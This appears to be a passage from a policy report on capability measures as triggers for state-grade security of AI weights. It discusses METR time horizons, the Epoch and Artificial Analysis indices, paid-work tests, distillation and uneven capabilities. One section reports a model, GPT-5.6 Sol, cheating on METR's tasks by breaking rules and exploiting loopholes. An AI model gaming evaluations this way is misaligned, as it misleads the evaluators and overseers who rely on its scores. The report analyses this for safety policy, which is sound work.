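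A rough calculation shows how much a single task can change the measured horizon. On the curve for Opus 4.5, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 per cent, and doubling it again lowers it to about 31. If the estimate depended only on five long tasks, solving one more would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, equivalent to about two doublings, or a horizon four times as long. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, so the real effect is smaller, but this sensitivity to a few long tasks is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR told readers that the group means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

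In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It reported Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours, which shows that the model has passed a one-day threshold but not whether it has passed a one-week or one-month threshold. The tasks that METR added in November extend the scale, but they are harder to make because someone has to write a task that takes weeks, find experts willing to spend weeks on it, and devise a fair way to score the result. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a set whose longest useful tasks are four times the current horizon would last about seven months.

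### How to score a model that cheats

Cheating complicated METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. METR normally treats an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Under that rule, Sol's 50 per cent horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the horizon rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

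METR also tried discarding the attempts. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it removed the data for several long tasks that the estimate depended on. According to R&D World, the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The highest of Sol's readings is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to roughly 18 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The scoring rule accounts for the entire gap, and neither extreme is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate what a thief would get, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did.

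Security planners usually prefer to assume the worst, which here would mean using the top of the interval. Opus 4.6 would then count as a 66-hour model, and Sol, if cheating attempts are excluded, as one that can finish five-year projects. Any trigger below five years would require maximum protection for Sol, even though METR doubted that it was far ahead of other leading models. A developer that used METR's normal rule and the central estimate could report 11.3 hours for Sol and take no action.

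### Software tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated aims and results that no program can score. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the measure nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. He also objects that the human timings come from a very small, biased sample of people.

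METR accepts much of the criticism about the tasks. In 2025 it scored them on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. But performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 40-hour horizon in software and one a thousand times shorter in another job, its horizon in that job would be about 2.4 minutes.

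Some of the newly added tasks require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's own researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results suggest that a model can finish a week of programming and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing, which is much of what a research leader or military planner contributes.

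The companies' internal figures are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September post of the same name, reports how often the company's coding agents completed its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, the latter being about one eighteenth of a working week.

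Much of this gap may come from how each organisation times the work. METR's testers are new to a project, while a company's staff know it well. In one comparison on METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes OpenAI's staff two hours could easily take a newcomer a day or more. The right reference depends on who steals the weights. A state whose engineers lack experience with frontier AI is closer to the newcomer, so METR's longer timings may be a better measure of what it would gain from the theft than OpenAI's.

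Naam thinks that a more basic problem than timing is the gap between horizons on METR's scale and those on real work. At 80 per cent success, he puts the horizon on real internal tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His estimates on METR's scale, derived from a composite capability index, are 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such estimates imply.

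OpenAI's published percentages give his argument some support. On curves drawn through them, the 50 per cent horizon rose from 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, so the 80 per cent horizons are extrapolations and their close match with Naam's figure may be luck. But METR assumes in its forecasts for reliable work that horizons at different success rates grow at much the same pace, and that may not hold outside its tests.

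### What a 50 per cent success rate is worth to a thief

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. An employee who failed at half of their assignments would not keep their job for long. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

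The objection is weaker when a user can easily check the result. A state trying to speed up a program or find a flaw in a rival's software can run the model many times and keep whatever works. Repeated attempts don't help on every task, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at each task would therefore solve about two thirds of them. If every attempt had an independent, even chance of success, six attempts would solve 98 per cent.

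No quick test can separate the good half of a model's intelligence assessments or logistics plans from the bad half, so someone has to check all of them. The 80 per cent horizon is a better guide to the model's value for such work, but the model still fails one time in five at that task length, and the horizon doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

### Measuring in dollars

METR has also proposed a measure that takes costs into account, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The costs include human labour, running the AI and computing power for experiments.

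METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up an already highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

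An expenditure horizon measures how much useful work a given budget buys, which is closer to what a thief would want to know. It also doesn't require a pass mark. But METR has tested it on only one contest, with a very uncertain estimate of the human cost. The prices would also differ for a state that already owns the chips, pays its engineers less or can't buy more computing power.

### A better forecast than gauge

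Task length is easier for outsiders to check than a company's own estimate of its research speed. METR is independent, publishes its analysis code and keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, partly so that developers can't train models on them. It still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and OpenAI had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol before publication. METR does not test every model. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those for which it had no time-horizon estimate. A binding trigger would need an evaluator with guaranteed access and enough staff to test every leading model.

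A developer could influence the measured horizon without seeing the private tasks. Training on similar programming problems would raise it, perhaps by more than it raised the model's usefulness for other work. A developer that wanted a low measurement could test the model with poor tools or little computing power. METR tries to prevent this by adjusting the tools to each model and checking that it had enough computing power. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the finished weights are on a server throughout.

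The trend is more useful than any single measurement because it allows a forecast before training starts. Errors in the scale also matter less for a forecast than for a judgment about one model. If METR's tasks overstate real ability tenfold, a forecast based on a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is off by about a year. That matters when security takes two or three years to build, but a developer can allow for the error by starting earlier. It doesn't have that option when deciding whether a model it has already trained needs SL3 or SL5.

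Time horizon therefore suits the lower value of a two-value trigger, the one at which construction begins. A developer could set that value at, say, eight hours, where METR's original tasks still gave usable readings, and rely on other evidence to decide when the protection must be working. The rule would also have to cover models whose time horizon is too long to measure, as Mythos Preview's was in May. For a construction trigger, the safest choice is to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold, since a false alarm costs only money. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 would have crossed an eight-hour threshold in February 2026, so a developer adopting one now would have to start building immediately.

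## Composite capability indices and tests of paid work

METR's time horizons come mainly from software tasks, and most of those tasks are now too easy for the best models. A composite capability index depends less on any one set of tasks, because it combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and its maintainers can add harder ones as models master the old ones. The two indices discussed here are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

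### How Epoch puts models and tests on one scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests, and a score of 90 per cent on an easy benchmark may show less ability than 30 per cent on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors. The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as follows:

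score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

The next table applies the formula to three models, using the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated. They fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The harder benchmark is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4.

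| Model | Ability | Predicted score, WinoGrande | Predicted score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 80% |

The harder benchmark separates the models clearly, but WinoGrande barely does. In practice, the researchers start with scores and calculate abilities from them. A new model that scored 60 per cent on the harder benchmark would have an ability of 2.3 + ln(0.6/0.4)/4, or about 2.4. The difficulties are also unknown in advance, so the researchers looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works only if enough models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and the researchers left out any model with three or fewer results.

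Epoch AI sets the scale of its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 mini scores about 142 at its medium setting. Epoch AI reports that the model scored 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems.

The index agrees fairly well with METR's measure. Ho and colleagues found that ability accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. Their conversion from ability to time horizon gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's figures. This agreement is some evidence that both measure something real, but not that either measures value to a state, because both favour problems with checkable answers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean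 towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of paid work.

### A trip value of 161.5

If a government required SL4 security for every model scoring 161.5 or more on Epoch's index, a model could come under the requirement without changing. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, so neither would have needed SL4 security. In September, Epoch AI put the same models at 162.5 and 161.7, so both would have needed it.

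Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or test results, so a model's score can rise or fall even if nobody has tested that model again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch table to 153.1 in September. Epoch has said it may also revisit the two reference scores of 130 and 150, which could change what a score of 161.5 means.

These movements are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval is as wide as about five months of progress at the frontier. In the September table, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, with similar intervals. A limit of 161.5 would require state-grade security for Opus 5 but not for Sol, even though the difference between their scores could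 easily be chance. Applying the limit to the upper end of each interval would cover both models as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, while applying it to the lower end would cover none of the four.

A regulator could freeze one edition of the index but could not then add harder benchmarks, so the estimates would become less reliable as models mastered the old ones. Using the upper end of the interval is probably better for a trigger that only starts construction. A limit that imposes SL5 working conditions on researchers needs a more precise measurement than Epoch's index currently provides.

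A developer could also propose its own index. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones. A rule would therefore have to name both the index and the organisation that calculates it.

### An average whose contents change

Artificial Analysis uses simpler arithmetic. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25 per cent. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4:

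(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 ≈ 26

The average doesn't adjust for how hard the tests are, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. The January version replaced three older tests, and the highest score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. By September, after two more revisions, the same model scored 51 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 53. A trigger set at 55 would have applied to Opus 5 in August, but to neither model in September.

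Even a change of grader can affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers and corrected one set of tasks. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

These revisions make the index better at its purpose, comparing the newest models, but unsuitable for a law that relies on a fixed score keeping its meaning. Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress because version 5 re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis has since introduced a separate Progress Index. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, it follows Epoch's approach and covers models released since November 2022. Such a scale would suit a legal trigger better, though it would have the same problem with recalculated scores.

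The result also depends on how much computing the model may use for each task. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 at its highest setting, which cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost $0.98. A developer that reported only the low setting could make the leading model look barely better than the best open-weight models of the time, which scored 32. A security trigger should use the score at the highest setting, because a thief could run the model at that setting.

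Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that decline some requests or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. The published score therefore describes the product customers get, but someone with the weights could run the model without those safeguards. Outsiders could not score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public, and weight security matters most for unreleased models.

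### Has anyone used an index value as a trigger?

None of the laws based on training compute sets an index score at which weights need state-grade security, and neither do the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Diffusion Rule came closest, since it used combined benchmark results to exempt models weaker than the best open one. Anthropic uses how fast its internal index is rising, rather than its level, as evidence about the research threshold.

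Changes in the slope are also hard to detect reliably. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting when the rate of progress doubles. On artificial data that contained no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

### Scoring generality

Both indices start with whatever tests are available, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts from psychologists' account of human intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

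The score makes the word "general" more precise and shows which abilities a model lacks. But equal weights suit a definition of human-like breadth better than an estimate of what a thief would gain. Improving from poor to excellent at understanding speech adds as many points as the same improvement in reasoning, though better reasoning would be worth far more to a foreign research programme. A model could also be extremely valuable while scoring well below 100 per cent, since its users can partly make up for a poor memory by giving it written notes.

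### Tests based on paid work

Another approach is to test models on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks include producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

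Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, with AI models as judges. It rates the results with chess's Elo system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 times out of 11. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.5 led in April 2026 with 1,785, but the scale did not yet use human experts as its reference point. From June, a score of 1,000 represented the human expert, which would have made that score a natural trigger value. In September, Artificial Analysis tied the scale to an AI model instead, and in October it dropped the test from its main index.

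The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, is a more demanding test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That result is more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since, so it is a poor guide to how much freelance work they could do now.

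Measured capability depends heavily on the choice of test. In autumn 2025, leading models matched professionals on nearly half of the paid tasks in GDPval but completed one fortieth of those in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval gives the model the relevant files and asks for a document or similar output, whereas a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can involve many files in unusual formats, and a single serious fault makes the whole job unusable. A trigger set at "half of paid work" could have been met on GDPval in 2025 while remaining far from met on the Remote Labor Index.

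Newer tests are meant to fill the gap between these two. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15 per cent of the current Artificial Analysis index, has 91 tasks drawn from simulated business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of files. But the model does each task separately and can't build on its earlier work. In AutomationBench-AA, models must complete office workflows across several simulated applications. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent with credit for partly finished work, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 per cent of the workflows. The lower figure is a better guide to how much work an employer, or someone who had stolen the model's weights, could leave it to do unsupervised.

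Running cost also affects what a stolen model is worth, but neither index includes it in the score. When Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. If the difference reflects the computing power each needs, a state with a fixed number of chips could get more than twice as much work from Astra as from Fable, though prices are only a rough guide because they include the developer's profit. Speed can also improve. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes.

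Company revenue is a measure of capability that doesn't rely on artificial tasks. Customers pay for what they find useful, and auditors already check the accounts. But a model brings in no revenue while the developer is training it and using it internally before release. Revenue can therefore confirm that earlier models were valuable, but a trigger based on it would come too late to protect the next one. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and the number of rivals.

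### Military value

Neither index is designed to measure military value. None of the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index covers logistics under attack, intelligence analysis or operational planning. Epoch calculates a separate cyber skills score, which includes tests not in its general index. This score comes closer to measuring military value, but it covers only one dangerous skill and would suit a domain-specific trigger.

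A defence ministry could adapt GDPval by having officers compare a model's plans with plans written by their colleagues. Grading would be much harder than for a legal brief, because a plan's quality depends on how an enemy reacts, and real outcomes are rare. War games could provide substitutes, but they reward skill at the game. A government that ran such tests would have reason to keep the results secret, since rivals could use them to decide which model to steal. A public trigger for broad value therefore has to use civilian work as a stand-in, on the assumption that a model which is excellent at engineering, programming and analysis would also help an army.

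### Protecting a model according to its lead

All these measures are of how good a model is. A relative trigger instead depends on how much better the model is than anything a rival can already download or build. If the developer is two years ahead, theft could save the rival two years of work, and that saving shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

Epoch's index gives a rough estimate of how far closed models lead open-weight ones. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it became one of the two leading open-weight models. It scored 157.3, 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in the table at the time. At 14 points a year, that gap is about 4.4 months. The next table instead measures the lead from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score.

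| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

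The lag for Kimi K3 could be from about three to seven months, given the 90 per cent interval around its score. Published estimates for 2026 are similar. Epoch puts the general lag at about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

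A relative trigger keeps up with progress without anyone amending a law, and it releases models from expensive protection once they are ordinary. It also depends less on the edition of the index, because a recalculation that moves both models' scores in the same direction mostly preserves the gap between them.

The size of the leading model's lead over the strongest open model depends on the tests. IT之家 reports a lead of 3 points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points on version 5, which gives 60 per cent of its weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. Epoch AI has found some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, so public tests may understate the gap. Version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which may explain part of the increase.

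Even the 12-point gap depended on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Moonshot had announced the model but had not published its full weights when IT之家 wrote in late October. The best model with available weights scored 32, leaving a gap of 26 points. A relative trigger should count a rival model only from the day its weights can be downloaded.

It is harder to establish what a rival could build for itself. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a year after a model is trained with 10^26 FLOP, a rival could match it with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Their plausible range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year, so the time a rival needs could be a few months or several years. The rival's best model may also be secret, in which case the developer would overestimate its lead and buy more security than it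 needed, which is safer than buying too little.

The trigger could also affect what companies publish. A developer that released the weights of a slightly older model would reduce its measured lead, and therefore the security required for its newest model. Stealing the newest model would in fact be worth less to a rival that already had the older one. But the developer would have avoided the cost of security by giving away part of what the rule was meant to protect.

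### Distillation as an alternative to theft

A rival can benefit from a closed model without breaking into a data centre, by distilling it, which means training its own model on the answers the closed model gives through its normal public interface. This shortens the lag, because the rival learns from the finished model's behaviour without repeating all the research behind it.

Distillation can also be very cheap. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1. Buying that many from a closed model, at 10,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, would cost $80,000. That is less than 1 per cent of the $10 million that RAND allows for even a standard state operation. A state that could get most of the benefit through distillation would have little reason to attempt the more expensive theft of the weights.

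Distillation usually gives a rival less than the weights would. The rival sees only the answers the developer chooses to show, which may leave out the model's reasoning, and it needs a capable model of its own to train. The developer can also limit each customer's queries and close suspicious accounts. But securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so if the public can query a model, SL5 security for its weights protects only the part of its value that can't be copied from its answers.

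An unreleased model has no public interface, so outsiders can't distil it and theft is the main way to obtain it. Stealing a model before release also gains the thief more time. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models catch up four months after that, a thief who takes the weights at the start is seven months ahead of anyone who waits for an open model. The case for state-grade security is therefore strongest before release, when outside evaluators have the least information about the model.

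### Is a lead of a few months worth stealing?

The measured lags give sceptics a good argument against expensive security. If anyone can download an equally good model within about four months, a thief gains only about four months. The thief must set up the stolen model and find uses for it in that time, and most armies and ministries take longer to adopt any new software. A developer that slowed its research by a fifth to prevent the theft would lose almost two and a half months a year, which is more than half of the lead it was protecting.

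A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Suppose that each gain of 14 points on Epoch's index doubled the speed of research. If two sides had equal computing power, the one ahead by Δ points would then progress 2^(Δ/14) times as fast as the other. With a 5-point lead, it would progress about 1.28 times as fast, so the lead would widen every month. If research speed did not depend on the model, both sides would progress at the same speed and the lead would stay the same.

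Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Open models did not fall steadily further behind on Epoch's index between late 2025 and mid-2026, even as AI did more of the research at leading companies, which counts against a rapidly widening lead. But METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic includes unreleased models that the public index doesn't cover, and the larger gap on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index suggests that public tests may understate the lead.

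The sceptics' calculation also assumes a single theft. An intelligence service that stayed inside a developer's network could copy each new model as it appeared and never be four months behind. It would save the cost of training each time and could use its computing power to run the models or do other research. The short lag is therefore a weak argument when theft is ongoing, at least for a developer whose models substantially speed up research.

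The short lag also limits how a relative trigger can work. An SL5 facility takes one to three years to build, so a four-month lead would be gone long before it was finished. A developer would therefore have to build the facility because it expected to keep producing leading models. The relative trigger could then determine which models go into the facility, and when an open model is good enough for one of them to leave.

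## Whether uneven capability profiles defeat general triggers

Compute, research automation, task length and composite indices each place a model on a single scale. Critics object that a single scale can't describe AI capabilities adequately. A model may write software better than most professionals and still fail at office work that people find no harder, a pattern often called jaggedness.

The objection to general triggers for weight security is that capabilities rise at different speeds, so there is no single point at which a model becomes "near-general". On this view, two models with the same score can be dangerous in different ways. A trigger is supposed to determine which attacker a security team must stop and by when, but the team can't work out either from the score alone.

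### Rejecting the threshold or doubting its precision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject general thresholds. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argued that no level of capability brings sudden economic or military effects by itself. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate strategic consequences. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would not help businesses plan or governments choose safety measures. In their view, the large effects come from diffusion, as organisations slowly adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it.

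If they are right, a state that steals a capable model gains little until its ministries and companies learn to use it. This argument is persuasive for logistics or administration, where adoption takes years, but less so for codebreaking or AI research, where a small expert organisation could put a stolen model to work almost at once.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a milder argument in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). She expects the unevenness to last because developers can most easily train skills whose results a computer can check, and because many jobs depend on context that a model doesn't have. If so, a government that waits for a model to become good at everything may still be waiting long after the model's best skills have transformed some fields. This is a reason to distrust the label "general", but it doesn't make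 measuring capability useless.

Anthropic's doubts come from running a system of thresholds for more than two years. It found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because some models had clearly approached one but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human volunteers could provide better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

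Anthropic's experience with a biological weapons trigger shows that even a threshold for one well-defined danger can be hard to apply. Because that trigger is domain-specific, the experience isn't evidence against general triggers in particular.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also sees this as a problem of precision. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, and direct estimates of risk, which nobody can yet make reliably. The paper leaves open how to decide when a model has crossed a threshold and how to use several kinds of threshold together.

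In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington research institute, writes that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent. He wants evaluators to ask instead how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for a person with no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

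Only Narayanan and Kapoor reject a general threshold on principle. The others give reasons to expect errors, but an error-prone trigger may still be better than none.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 in five domains, where a model scoring 50 matches a competent professional and one scoring above 80 beats nearly every specialist.

| Domain | Level model | Peaked model |
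|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 60 | 52 |
| AI research | 60 | 52 |
| Cyberattack | 60 | 92 |
| Biology | 60 | 52 |
| Planning and office work | 60 | 52 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

A state would want the level model for ordinary work on a large scale, while even a criminal group could use the peaked model as a weapon. The next table shows which triggers each model trips.

| Trigger | Level model | Peaked model |
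|---|---|---|
| Average of 60 or more | Yes | Yes |
| Average of 65 or more | No | No |
| AI research score of 58 or more | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack score of 80 or more | No | Yes |
| Any domain at 80 or more | No | Yes |

The two triggers based on averages treat the models the same, and the one set at 65 misses the model that could serve as a weapon. A different average can separate them. If the evaluators raise each score to the fourth power, average the results and take the fourth root, the level model still scores 60 but the peaked model scores 67. A geometric mean lowers the peaked model's score to 58. Marking down an uneven model makes sense in a definition of AGI that requires breadth, but a security trigger should mark it up, because a thief can choose to use the model only for what it does best.

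Uneven growth can also make a general trigger come too late. Suppose a developer's models score 50 in every domain, and then the average rises by 10 points a year while the cyberattack score rises by 20. The cyberattack score reaches 80 after 18 months, when the average is only 65. If the developer plans to have its security ready when the average reaches 80, the security will be 18 months late.

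The example is a weaker objection to general triggers when the question is which attacker to stop. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a developer that has reached SL4 because states want the model with the even profile has also protected the peaked model against criminals. The average does not distinguish the two models, but above a certain value both may need SL4.

### How uneven the models of 2026 are

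Real profiles are also uneven. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but Mythos Preview effectively halved the strength of its key in 60 hours of work. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would cut the work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

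Anthropic's models did much worse in the company's test of research judgement, described earlier. They seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already strong. Anthropic had selected those cases because the researcher had chosen well, which exaggerates the models' weakness.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyberattack ability more directly, using a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company's network.

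Unlike an index score, the range identifies the attack, its steps and how often the model succeeds. With that information, a security team can ask whether a criminal group could use the model and how much expertise the group would still need. But Mythos Preview was also among the strongest models on METR's general measure, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so its strength was not limited to attacking networks.

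In biology, a model that scores well may pose very little danger. Musheno cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. But a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the practical work. A developer relying on the first result would defend against amateurs, while one relying on the second might worry only about people who already had a laboratory and training.

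Some dangerous models would score very low on a general measure. CSIS reports that in 2026 researchers used specialised models of genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such a model can't draft a contract or fix a program, so its average score across many kinds of work would be close to zero.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

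In early December 2026, AI companies' work on encryption showed how valuable a single narrow skill could be to a state. Two sets of findings became public within 48 hours of each other, and much of the early alarm came from people confusing them.

Anthropic published the first set on Monday 30 November, in four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most important paper concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both rely on structured-lattice problems, which cryptographers believe even a quantum computer can't solve quickly. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning its running time grows more slowly as the keys get longer.

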